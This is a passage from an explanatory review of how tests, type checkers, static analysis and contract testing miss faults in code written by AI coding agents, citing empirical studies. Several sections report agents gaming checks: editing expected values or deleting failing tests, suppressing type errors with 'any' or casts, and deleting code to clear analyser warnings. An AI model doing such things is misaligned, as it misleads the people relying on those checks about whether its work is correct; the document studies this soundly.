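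Repeated correction, which is how agents usually work, didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues gave the models the error messages from tests that had failed to run and let them revise their tests for three rounds. When the models could see the buggy code, these revisions added an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 bug-detecting tests per model.

### Mocks and the author's beliefs

A mistaken belief can enter a test through a mock as well as through an expected value. A mock is a stand-in for a component that the tested code depends on, such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let a developer test a payment without moving money. But the test's author decides how the mock behaves, so the test checks the code against the author's idea of the component.

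The refund function passes its result to a payment service that takes amounts in cents. Suppose the agent writes the code as if the service took euros. It also writes a mock service that accepts any amount, and a test asserting that the mock receives 90. The test passes, but it never calls the real service, which would process the same number as 90 cents.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in 1.25 million commits from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories with configuration files for agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of the agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26 percent of the others.

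The difference is smaller within repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other authors. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27 and 24 percent, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. The comparison also doesn't adjust for commit size. Agents' commits tend to be larger, which gives them more chances to include a mock.

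*Testing with Coding Agents*, the study of 391 Java repositories, does adjust for size and detects no difference. It compares individual new tests of the same length within the same repository. The odds of a test creating a mock are 0.85 times as high when an agent is involved, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.19, so agents could use mocks somewhat less or somewhat more than people do. The two studies also differ in language and unit of comparison. Neither measured whether the mocks behaved like the real components or whether the tests missed any faults because of them. The evidence that agents use too many mocks is therefore weak, although a wrong mock can hide a fault.

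### Tests that a change makes stale

A test can also become stale, meaning that it no longer properly checks the behaviour affected by a code change. Suppose the shop has no rule for rounding refunds, so a test with a payment of 999 cents and a fee of 10 percent accepts any result from 899 to 900 cents. The shop then decides always to round down, and an agent changes the function. The old test still passes, but it would also pass if the agent had made the function round up by mistake.

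*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents find such tests. It contains 314 past commits from 10 Java projects. For each commit, the agent receives the project with the new production code and the old tests, and has to update the tests. The researchers compare its edits with the original developers' edits. They distinguish tests that fail after the change, stale tests that still pass but that the developers updated, and new tests that the developers added.

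One task comes from jsoup, a library for processing web pages. A developer changed how the library indents certain elements when it prints a page, and three tests failed because the output looked different. A fourth test removed the line breaks from the output before comparing it, so it passed with either format. The developer rewrote that test to compare the formatted text. Claude Code and OpenCode, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, using GPT-5.3 Codex, repaired the three failing tests, but none of them updated the stale test that still passed.

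Shang and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model and scored them with F1, which combines the share of the developers' edits that an agent found with the share of the agent's edits that matched them. The average F1 was 60 percent for failing tests, 53 percent for missing tests and 36 percent for stale ones. The agents found on average only 42 percent of the stale tests, because they worked mainly by running the tests and repairing whatever failed, and stale tests don't fail.

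The prompt probably raised these scores in one way and lowered them in another. It included a warning that some tests might be outdated, which agents often would not get in ordinary work. But it also included an instruction to stop once the relevant tests passed and covered the changed code well enough, and outdated tests can meet both conditions. The developers' edits are also an imperfect standard, because developers sometimes improve a passing test that was still adequate and may overlook an inadequate one.

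### How agents change existing test suites

*Testing with Coding Agents* finds that agents edit old tests less often than people do, as we would expect if they neglect those tests in real projects too. The paper compares pull requests with agent involvement to human ones of the same size in the same repository, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026.

In a typical repository, 55 percent of the pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 46 percent of the human ones. The difference almost disappears when the study pools all repositories, because agents were more active in projects that change tests less often. Among pull requests that changed tests, those with an agent were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

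This fits the TEBench results but doesn't prove that agents leave more stale tests. Developers may give agents tasks that call for new tests and maintain existing tests themselves. The study also didn't measure how many of the unedited tests needed an update.

The new tests look at least as complete as human ones. Of the test methods added with an agent, 6.4 percent contained no assertion or other explicit check, compared with 10.6 percent of those added by people. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the measure ignores assertions in separate helper functions, where people put them more often. The measure also doesn't test whether the asserted value is correct, so the refund test that asserts 90 counts as having an explicit check.

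Agents have sometimes made failing tests pass by editing the expected values or deleting the tests. The study doesn't establish whether they weaken tests more often than people do. When agents modified an existing test, they removed or rewrote an assertion in 14 percent of cases, about as often as people did. They added or rewrote one in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 19.6 percent for people. A rewritten assertion counts as both a removal and an addition, and the data don't show whether it became stricter or looser.

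A test is most clearly weakened when it loses every explicit check. This happened to 0.79 percent of the test methods modified with an agent and 0.49 percent of those modified by people. But a few projects account for most of these cases, and in a typical repository, agents do this less often than people, according to estimates from the statistical model. Some cases may also be harmless because the assertions were moved into helper functions.

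### Hiding the code from the test writer

One remedy for fault-enforcing tests is to take the expected values from somewhere other than the code. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in which a model read the buggy method, wrote a short description of what it was meant to do, and then wrote tests from that description without the body of the method. In a stronger variant, the model looked for mistakes and omissions before describing how a corrected method should behave.

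| What the model saw when writing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Tests that detected the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for mistakes | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 1.9% | 5.0% |
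| Fixed code, for comparison | 0.5% | 8.5% |

A description helped only when the researchers also removed the buggy code. Telling the model to look for mistakes made almost no difference while it was still given that code. When the researchers used the stronger description and removed the code, the tests detected the bug in an average of 87 of the 318 methods, up from 45. The share of tests that failed on both the buggy and the fixed code also rose slightly, from about 16 to 18 percent.

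Even the best descriptions were written from the faulty code, and some repeated the fault. The researchers read all 318 descriptions from each of two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions preserved the bug in 15 percent of cases and gave the correct behaviour in 62 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21 and 47 percent. A model that sees a payment in cents and a division by 10,000 in the refund function could reasonably describe the result as a refund in euros, and the test would again expect 90.

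The original request is a better source of expected results, because it is written before the code and might specify that refunds are in cents. The evidence for using it is encouraging but limited. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, writing assertions from the exercise description instead of the code improved only some of the test suites. The agents in *SWEPatchTest* also worked from a description, and they rejected most wrong patches but many correct ones too. A request can omit the unit, and a model that writes both the code and the test can misread the request both times.

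Writing the tests first has a similar purpose. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an experiment from *On the Risk of Coding Before Testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) in which generating tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25 to about 14 percent.

### Meta's tests that are meant to fail

The earlier version of the program is another source of expected values. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the earlier version to look for regressions before a change is merged. Most generated tests are supposed to pass, so that the project can keep them. The system at Meta instead looks for catching tests, which pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Since a catching test fails on the proposed change, the project can't merge the two together, and the test serves only as a warning.

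The system runs overnight on changes that another tool has rated as risky. One method treats the change as a mutant and asks a model for tests that distinguish the new version from the old one. This produces many false alarms, because the tests also flag behavior that the author meant to change.

A second method tries to take the author's intention into account. A model reads the code, title and summary of the change and lists ways that implementing it could go wrong. It turns each of these risks into a mutant of the old version, then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutant. The system runs these tests on the real change and keeps those that fail. This method found at least one such test for 7.9 percent of the changes, compared with 4.0 percent for the simpler method.

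A failing test doesn't show whether the new behaviour is wrong or intended. Meta filtered the results with fixed rules and language models, which reduced human review by about 70 percent. From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the researchers asked engineers whether the change in behaviour behind each of 41 failing tests was intentional. The engineers quickly confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production. They needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change.

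About four in five of these reports did not lead to a confirmed bug, which seems acceptable when the check takes minutes and the changes are risky. The results show that the system can prevent serious failures, but Becker and colleagues did not determine how many bugs it missed.

If the agent's refund function had replaced a working one, a catching test could show an engineer that a refund had changed from 9,000 to 90. If the shop had never had a refund function, there would be no earlier result to compare against, and someone would have to work out from the request that the refund should be 9,000.

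## Type checkers and static analysis

A test runs a program on chosen inputs. A type checker analyzes the code without running it and covers every possible input, but it checks a much coarser property. A type is a set of values together with the operations that make sense for them. The checker works out the type of each expression, compares it with the types the author declared, and rejects the program if they conflict, for example when the code passes text to a function declared to take a number.

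### What type soundness promises

A type system is sound if the checker's conclusions always hold when the program runs. If the checker gives an expression $e$ the type $T$, and running $e$ produces the value $v$, then $v$ must belong to $T$:

$$e : T \ \text{ and } \ e \Downarrow v \ \Longrightarrow \ v \in T,$$

where $e \Downarrow v$ means that $e$ evaluates to $v$. The running program also never reaches an operation that makes no sense for its operands, such as calling a number as if it were a function. A sound checker therefore rules out certain run-time errors on all inputs, which no practical number of tests could do.

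A type checker's guarantee covers only certain errors. In most languages, a well-typed program can still divide by zero, read past the end of a list, run forever or return a wrong value of the right type.

Wrong programs get past type checkers in two ways. Some are well typed, so even a sound checker accepts them. Others contain a type error, but the checker's rules allow it or the author has switched the check off.

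### Types in the refund function

The refund function takes two integers and returns an integer. Because 9,000 and 90 are both integers, a type checker accepts both the correct function and the agent's version.

Types can at least draw attention to rounding. In Python, ordinary division produces a float, so a checker reports an error if the function is declared to return an integer. The author then has to convert the result, but the checker accepts the conversion whether it rounds up or down.

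A stricter project might define a type called Cents that wraps an integer. The type checker then reports an error if a plain integer or an amount of type Euros is passed to a function that takes Cents, which prevents some mix-ups. But the refund function still has to compute a number and wrap it. If the agent's version computes 90 and returns Cents(90), the code passes the type checker, which doesn't check whether the 90 was actually in cents, and the customer receives 90 cents.

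Some languages, such as F#, also support units of measure, which the checker follows through the arithmetic. Suppose the agent writes its conversion factor with units, as 100 cents per euro. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{cents} \times 90}{100 \times 100\ \text{cents/euro}} = 90\ \text{euros}.$$

The checker rejects the code because the function is declared to return cents. If the agent divides by a plain 10,000 instead, the checker doesn't catch the mistake, because cents divided by a number without units are still cents. Units of measure reveal the mistake only if the conversion factor has units.

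### Escape hatches

TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is deliberately unsound, partly so that it can work with existing JavaScript code. With the usual settings, for example, the checker treats the tenth element of a list of numbers as a number even if the list has only three elements. Authors can also bypass the checker themselves:

- The "any" type accepts every value and allows every operation on it.
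- A cast makes the checker treat a value as having a different type.
- A non-null assertion makes the checker assume that a value is not missing.
- A suppression comment hides the errors on a line.

The consequences of an incorrect cast depend on the language. Java checks the cast again when the program runs and stops with an error if the value has the wrong type. The TypeScript compiler removes all type information, so the program keeps running with the wrong value.

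Such values often come from outside the program. Suppose another service sends the payment as the text "10000", and the shop's code casts it to a number without checking. The shop then adds a delivery charge of 500 cents. JavaScript joins the two into the text "10000500", which the refund function converts to a number when it multiplies. With a fee of 10 percent, even the correct refund function pays back about 90,000 euros instead of 94.50, although every declared type is "number".

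### How many bugs type checkers catch

*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) tested how many bugs type checkers detect, using a random sample of 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, the researchers went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty part and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript 2.0. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the bugs, or 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11.5 to 18.5 percent). Most of these were the same bugs, so the two checkers together caught 63.

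Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78 percent came from implementing the specification incorrectly, like the refund of 90. Another common kind was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, which the checkers missed because wrong text has the same type as right text. TypeScript 2.0 caught 22 bugs that the previous version missed, because a new, stricter option made developers account for missing values.

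The 15 percent probably understates what type checking contributes, because it counts only bugs that had already reached public code, often after testing and review. A checker would also have stopped other mistakes before anyone committed them. However, Gao and colleagues read each fix before choosing their annotations, and they assumed a team that annotates its code thoroughly and attends to every error.

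Human programmers show a similar pattern. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022), a later paper with almost the same title, describes an earlier experiment in which static types helped with six of nine tasks but made no difference to fixing semantic errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing.

*The Power of Types* (Chen, Hernández López and colleagues, 2024) measured how often type checkers catch one kind of Python bug, in which a developer uses the wrong variable. They caught about 5 percent of real bugs of this kind in code without type annotations, and 15 to 18 percent in a sample that the researchers annotated. In most of these bugs, the checker could not tell the wrong variable from the right one by type.

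*From Logic to Toolchains* (Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner, 2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects, which already use a type checker. About 12 percent were type errors, often caused by unsafe casts, missing annotations or "any", all of which can let errors past the checker. Problems with build tools and configuration were the largest group, at about 27 percent, though two projects supplied 72 of those 172 bugs. The study can't show how many bugs the type checker prevented, because mistakes that developers fix before committing never become bug reports.

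### Type errors in model-written code

Language models make many type errors when they write code without a compiler. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues had open-weight models write short TypeScript programs. On average, 94 percent of the compilation errors were type errors and 6 percent were syntax errors.

They then built a system that checks each fragment a model proposes and blocks it if no continuation could produce a well-typed program. In one case, a model was about to pass a number to a function that takes text. The system blocked this, and the model converted the number to text first. When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the method cut compilation errors by more than half, but the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent.

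Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 failing programs written by seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 did not compile, and mismatched parameter types were one of the two most common reasons. The other 34,057 compiled but hit a run-time error during a test. Rust, which has the strictest compile-time checks of the four languages, had the most compilation failures and also the most run-time failures. The study excluded programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer, so its data would not have included the agent's refund function.

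Neither study used agents that could freely explore a repository and run its tools. An agent that runs the compiler will probably fix most of these errors before it opens a pull request, so, as with tests, a passing check on the pull request adds little new information.

AI-generated Python code also often calls library features that don't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found such calls in 8 to 40 percent of responses, depending on the model and the set of exercises. Static tools, including the type checkers mypy and pyright, detected 14 to 85 percent of these cases. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

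The researchers also read 600 of the failures to estimate the most such tools could catch, which they put at 77 percent for one set of exercises and 48.5 percent for another. The tools miss some errors because they depend on the data, such as a table column that mixes numbers with text, and others because the library's annotations are too vague. For example, one program passed a list of pairs to a function that needs a one-dimensional list, but the annotations did not record the number of dimensions. In the set with the 77 percent limit, the tools flagged 57 percent of the sampled failures, but only 38 percent for the correct reason. Tests and type checkers overlap considerably in catching invented features, since a test that ran the faulty line would usually expose one at once.

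### Casts and "any" in agents' pull requests

An agent can clear a type error by correcting the code or by bypassing the type checker, for example with TypeScript's "any" type. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent and 269 human pull requests from the AIDev dataset that made type-related changes in TypeScript. The agents' pull requests added "any" 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for the human ones. The agents' pull requests also contained more casts and non-null assertions. Copilot was an exception, removing "any" more often than it added it.

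This is weak evidence that agents avoid type checks more than people do. Lee and colleagues counted additions per pull request and did not adjust for the size of the change. The agents also used more of the other advanced type features, including safe ones. They averaged between 5.5 and 6.7 different features per pull request, compared with 2.7 for people. Larger changes, or tasks that need more work on types, could explain much of the gap.

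The paper also reports that projects accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' type-related pull requests and 25.3 percent of the human ones. These rates are hard to compare because projects rejected only 2.6 percent of the human pull requests, leaving 72 percent neither accepted nor rejected. The difference is therefore at most weak evidence that reviewers overlook the problem. Little research compares agents with human developers, and how often agents suppress type errors relative to people remains largely unmeasured.

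### Adding types without changing behaviour

Suppression comments are sometimes the careful choice, because an agent may otherwise alter the program's behaviour to satisfy the type checker. In *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), agents add type annotations to old JavaScript projects that may have no tests to catch such a change. After every edit, the system therefore compiles the code to plain JavaScript, which removes the annotations, and compares the result with the compiled original. If the two differ, the edit changed more than types, and the system warns the agent.

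When an agent can't resolve an error without changing behaviour, it adds a suppression comment. If the error looks like a bug, the comment marks it for a person to examine. Otherwise, the comment explains why the code is valid even though the checker rejects it.

Pohle tried the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two company projects with 81,000 lines of code. It dealt with all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for about 25 dollars, while an experienced developer had needed a working day. However, it did so largely by suppressing the errors. On average, 383 suppressions were necessary and 26 could have been avoided with more precise work. Both projects then passed the type checker but still contained their bugs.

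The comparison makes review easier because a reviewer who knows that an edit changed only annotations can look for behaviour changes elsewhere. It doesn't establish that the annotations are right, since compilation removes false annotations as well as true ones. If an agent annotated the faulty refund function, the compiled code would not change and would still return 90.

### What pattern-based analysers add

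Type checkers are one form of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Another common form searches for known suspicious patterns. SonarQube, a widely used tool, has rules for problems such as calls with the wrong number of arguments, identical code in both branches of a condition, and functions too complicated to follow easily. Such rules can flag code that is well typed and passes every test. They can also check code in languages like Python, where many projects have few type annotations.

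A static analysis rule describes code that is usually wrong in any project, so it can't cover a decision specific to one project. No general rule forbids dividing by 10,000. A rule against unexplained numbers might flag that division, but it would also flag the correct division by 100.

Text patterns also produce false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used simple ones to scan pull requests. An early version of the pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that problem about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

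### Warnings in merged agent fixes

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by agents in Python projects. They scanned each project before and after the merge and counted the new issues. The pull requests came from AIDev, so they date from no later than July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests | With a new issue | Mean new issues | Most in one pull request |
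|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 0.5 | 30 |
| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 2.2 | 94 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 1.0 | 22 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 8.3 | 233 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 4.6 | 35 |

Cursor's mean number of issues per pull request is about 17 times Codex's, but a single pull request contributed 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Without it, Cursor's mean would fall to 2.5. Larger changes also tend to contain more issues, so Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the number of changed lines. The medians were then broadly similar, and the differences between agents were not statistically significant, although Cursor's median remained higher.

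The adjusted comparison doesn't show that the agents are equally good. Most pull requests had no new issues, so the median for all Cursor pull requests would be zero. The reported medians therefore seem to cover only pull requests with at least one new issue, which leaves nine for Cursor and eight for Claude Code. A real difference could easily go undetected in samples this small.

Most of the 1,190 issues were maintainability problems, such as repeated text or complicated functions. SonarQube classified only 48 as bugs, and 23 of those were reports of calls with the wrong number of arguments. Python normally reports such a mistake only when the call runs, so if these warnings were correct, the projects had probably merged calls that no test ran. The researchers treated the warnings as signs of risk and did not confirm that each one was a real fault.

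This study has no human comparison group, but Kraishan compared agents with people in AIDev repositories. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, mainly for security-related patterns such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The share for Claude Code was 9.5 percent, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per added line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. The search provides little evidence about faults that no simple pattern describes.

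### Satisfying the analyser

Static analysers also allow warnings to be suppressed. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that judges whether each SonarQube warning is a real problem, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. In Java, a comment can suppress every warning on one line, while an annotation can suppress one rule for a whole class, including code added later, so the researchers instruct the agent to prefer the comment. Suppression is appropriate for a false alarm, but if the agent mistakes a real problem for one, the next scan will not report it.

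An agent can also remove a warning by breaking or deleting the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents repair violations of project rules that researchers had planted in pull requests. A static checker scored the repairs, and the researchers then checked whether the code still built and kept its features. The failure rate was highest in Rust, where 14 percent of the repairs that passed the static checker failed this second check. The agents had no compiler, and some called functions that did not exist. In two Python pull requests, some agents deleted code instead of repairing it.

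## Contracts between services, configuration and stored data

Tests, type checkers and static analysers usually examine one codebase at a time, but many systems consist of several programs that different teams write and release separately. A change can pass every check in its own codebase and still break a program elsewhere that depends on it.

Suppose the shop divides its software into services, which are programs that communicate over a network. The refund function now runs inside a refund service. When a customer cancels, an order service requests the refund amount from the refund service and passes it to the payment service, which takes amounts in cents. In the first exchange, the refund service is the provider and the order service is the consumer.

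### Why each part can pass its own checks

The agent's refund service returns an amount of 90 in euros, but the order service reads the amount as cents. The refund service's tests check for 90 and pass. The order service's tests also pass, because they use a mock that returns 9,000 instead of calling the refund service. Both type checkers accept the amount because both codebases declare it as an integer. No check compares the units used by the two services.

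Programs and the libraries they use have the same problem. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) points out that a program's tests often mock its libraries, while a library's own tests can't cover every way other programs use it. In one example, a Java project upgraded a library for converting data. The project's code and the library's function signatures stayed the same, but the new version needed a class that another library no longer contained, so the program crashed as soon as it tried to use the converter. The project's tests failed because they happened to run that code, but other projects may have no test that does.

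Testing all the services together would expose many of these faults, but such tests are slow and break easily. Contract testing is meant to give some of the same assurance while testing each service separately.

### How consumer-driven contract testing works

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) first described the method. In its example, the developers of a product-search service wanted to stop reporting whether items were in stock, because that field took a lot of resources to produce and no consumer used it. But the consumers checked every response against the complete description of the format, so removing the field would have broken them. Robinson proposed that each consumer's developers specify only what it needs and that the provider's developers run these expectations as tests. The tests show the provider's developers which parts they must preserve and which they can change.

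Pact, an open-source tool, applies the idea in six steps:

1. The consumer's developer describes a request, the smallest response the consumer needs and the condition the provider must be in. For example, order 123 exists with a payment of 10,000 cents and a fee of 10 percent, the request asks for its refund, and the response contains 9,000.
2. A test runs the consumer's real code, which sends its request to a mock provider.
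3. The mock compares the request with the expected one and returns the expected response. The test checks that the consumer handles it correctly.
4. Pact saves the requests and responses in a file, which is the contract.
5. In the provider's codebase, Pact sets up the stated condition, using code from the provider's team, and sends each recorded request to the real provider.
6. Pact compares the real response with the recorded one. The provider passes if its response contains at least the expected data, and Pact ignores any extra fields.

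The real provider has to reproduce the mock's answers, which ordinary mocking doesn't require, so a mistaken belief about the provider can make the last step fail. This works only if the comparison is strict enough and the expectations come from the consumer. Pact's *FAQ* compares generating the contract from a description of the interface to marking your own exam. The same weakness could arise if one agent changed both services and the contract.

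### Agreement on structure and on meaning

Two services can agree on the structure of a message but disagree about what it means. A schema describes the structure, such as which fields a response has and what type each one is. Pact can also match by type, or it can require an exact value. Pact's *Matching* page lists an "integer" rule that accepts any whole number and an "equal" rule that accepts only the given value. For order 123, these checks give different results:

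| Check on the refund field | 9,000 | 90 | The text "9000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema that requires an integer | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Match by type | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Exact match on 9,000 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Only the exact match detects the agent's mistake, but Pact's documentation generally recommends loose matching for responses. An older version of the matching guide says "it doesn't matter what value the provider actually returns" as long as the types match.

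Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* supports this advice with the example of a service that limits usernames to 20 characters. If a consumer puts that limit in its contract, the provider can't raise it to 50 without failing the contract test, even though the change would harm nobody. The documentation therefore leaves business rules to the provider's own tests. If the shop followed this division, those tests would have to catch the refund of 90, but the agent may have written them from the faulty code.

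Unlike a username limit, the unit of an amount affects whether the consumer uses the number correctly. One exact example would check the unit, and would otherwise fail only if the shop changed how it calculates that particular refund. Naming the field "refund_cents" would help a reader, but a match by type would still accept 90.

Even an exact match shows only that the two services agree. If the order service's developer also assumed the amount was in euros and recorded 90, the refund service would pass. The order service would then send 90 to the payment service, which would accept it as a valid number of cents. A contract between the order and payment services might not catch the error either, because 90 cents is a legitimate payment.

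Contracts also cover only the examples they contain. If every recorded response includes an empty list of refunds, no test checks the items a real list would contain. For this reason, Pact doesn't allow optional fields or lists of "zero or more" items, so developers have to record a separate example for each case.

### What contracts leave out

A provider can test only the expectations that consumers have recorded. Robinson limits the method to a single company or a closed group of known services, and Pact's FAQ advises against it when a provider has too many consumers to stay in direct contact with. Maintainers of a public library or web service usually don't know most of the programs that depend on it.

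Those programs may also depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Suppose the refund service has always listed refunds from oldest to newest, and an accounting program takes the last one as the most recent. An agent speeds up the code that produces the list but changes the order. The service still matches its documentation, but the accounting program now reports the wrong refund. According to Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, if an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have some user who depends on it. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, also reports that users frequently rely on unintended behaviour. Contracts help little here because people can't record a dependency they haven't noticed.

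Pact tests each exchange separately, so it doesn't check whether a sequence of requests works. It also doesn't check side effects. If the response to a payment request gets lost and the order service tries again, the payment service can process the payment twice and return a correct response both times. For services that communicate through message queues, Pact checks message content but not the queue, which may deliver messages twice or in the wrong order. Pact isn't suitable for testing speed either, so a response that arrives too late to be useful can still satisfy the contract.

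Robinson's idea of a contract was broader than Pact's. It could include availability, response time, and conversations in which a service has to remember earlier messages. Some of these gaps therefore come from how Pact implements contracts rather than from the original idea.

During a release, old and new versions often run side by side, so a new refund service that works with the new order service may also receive requests from the old one for a few minutes or days. *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019) describes how the UK government's payment service dealt with this. Before deploying a service, the pipeline checked its contract against the versions of the other services then running in the same environment. This check is stronger than comparing the latest versions in the repositories, but it requires an accurate record of what is running.

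Pact's FAQ recommends making incompatible changes in stages. To switch from euros to cents, the shop would add a new field for cents, move every consumer to it and only then remove the old field. If an agent instead changes the meaning of the existing field in one pull request, any consumer still running the old code will misread it, and type matching will not detect the change.

### Updates to libraries

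Libraries change too, and their maintainers decide when. Semantic versioning, a common convention, says that maintainers should increase the first part of the version number when an update is incompatible with existing code. Chen and colleagues found that maintainers often break this convention, and that tools detect changed signatures well but changed behaviour much less reliably.

Estimates of how many incompatible updates change behaviour vary widely. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study in which behaviour changes made up 68.1 percent of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked in packages from npm, the main JavaScript package collection. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) cites a finding that 80 percent of incompatibilities are syntactic, meaning the code no longer compiles or links. The two figures are not directly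 comparable because the npm figure includes only changes that maintainers marked as breaking.

Many projects rely on their tests to decide whether a library update is safe. Hejderup and Gousios (2022), in *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, measured how well this works. In 521 well-tested Java projects, the tests covered 58 percent of calls to libraries the projects used directly and 21 percent of calls to libraries they used only through other libraries. The researchers then simulated faulty updates to the libraries of 262 Java projects by making small changes to the libraries' code. On average, the tests detected 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent of those in indirect ones.

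The researchers placed these faults in functions that the tests already ran, so a complete lack of coverage can't explain the misses. Tests probably detect a smaller share of faults across all the library code a project uses. But the faults were artificial, and real updates may fail more visibly. A tool that traced which changed functions a project could reach flagged 74 percent of the direct faults and 64 percent of the indirect ones, but it was more prone to false alarms.

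Raj and colleagues had models write the missing tests. They used GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS, which are all well behind current models, and prohibited mocks so that the tests would run the real library. In the best configuration, the tests detected 27 of 89 real breaking updates by passing with the old library version and failing with the new one. Most of these updates caused crashes, which a test can detect with almost no oracle. The tests missed most other changes in behaviour.

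Agents often fail to complete difficult upgrades. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 203 real upgrades that had required developers to repair their code. Sixty-five of these tasks were not solved by any combination. The best combination, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, passed the hidden tests in 49.3 percent of the tasks. It ran tests or a build in 169 of its 203 attempts, so most of its failures can't be due to skipping these checks.

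Language models labelled the 1,262 failed attempts and could give each one several labels. They labelled 36.5 percent as incomplete migrations and 31.5 percent as having code that ran but behaved wrongly after the upgrade. In one task, the new version of a database query engine raised an error when a number became too large, which the old version had not done. Code could compile after the upgrade and still fail to handle this new behaviour. Most routine updates should be easier than these, because Luo and colleagues selected cases where changing the version number was not enough. The paper also cites a failure outside benchmarks, in which an automated upgrade at Spotify passed its safety checks but failed after deployment.

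### Breaking changes in agent and human pull requests

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents and people break interfaces that other code may use. The study covered 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all of them Python changes that added features, fixed bugs, improved performance, restructured code or did routine upkeep (which the dataset labels "chore").

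Their tool reconstructed the altered fragments of each changed file in each commit, as they were before and after the change. It parsed both versions and looked for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the detected cases, and one confirmed 90 while the other confirmed 88.

| Type of change | Agents: files with a potential break | People: files with a potential break |
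|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Restructuring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five types | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents had a lower rate of potential breaks than people for new features and bug fixes, but a higher rate for the other three types of change. The agents' rate for restructuring is the most worrying, because restructuring is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Measured by pull request, 11.3 percent of the agents' and 21.2 percent of people's contained at least one potential break.

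The comparison has serious weaknesses. Human pull requests averaged 36 changed files, counting a file once for every commit that changed it, while agent pull requests averaged about 5. A few very large human pull requests could therefore affect the human rates considerably. The study also relies on AIDev, whose data is old and whose human pull requests come from more popular repositories. The researchers did not compare pull requests within the same repository or give confidence intervals for the differences.

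A potential break may also not be a mistake, since the removed function may have had no users, or removing it may have been the purpose of the change. The tool can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves the interface the same, so it would flag renaming the refund function but not making it return 90. The study gives some reason to review agents' restructuring and maintenance changes carefully, but it doesn't establish that agents break other programs less often than people do.

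### Changes that depend on live systems

The effect of some changes depends on information that the repository doesn't contain. A configuration change might make the order service wait at most two seconds for the payment service. This works if the payment service usually answers in one second and fails if it usually needs three. The configuration file is valid in both cases, and tests using a mock that answers immediately won't reveal the difference.

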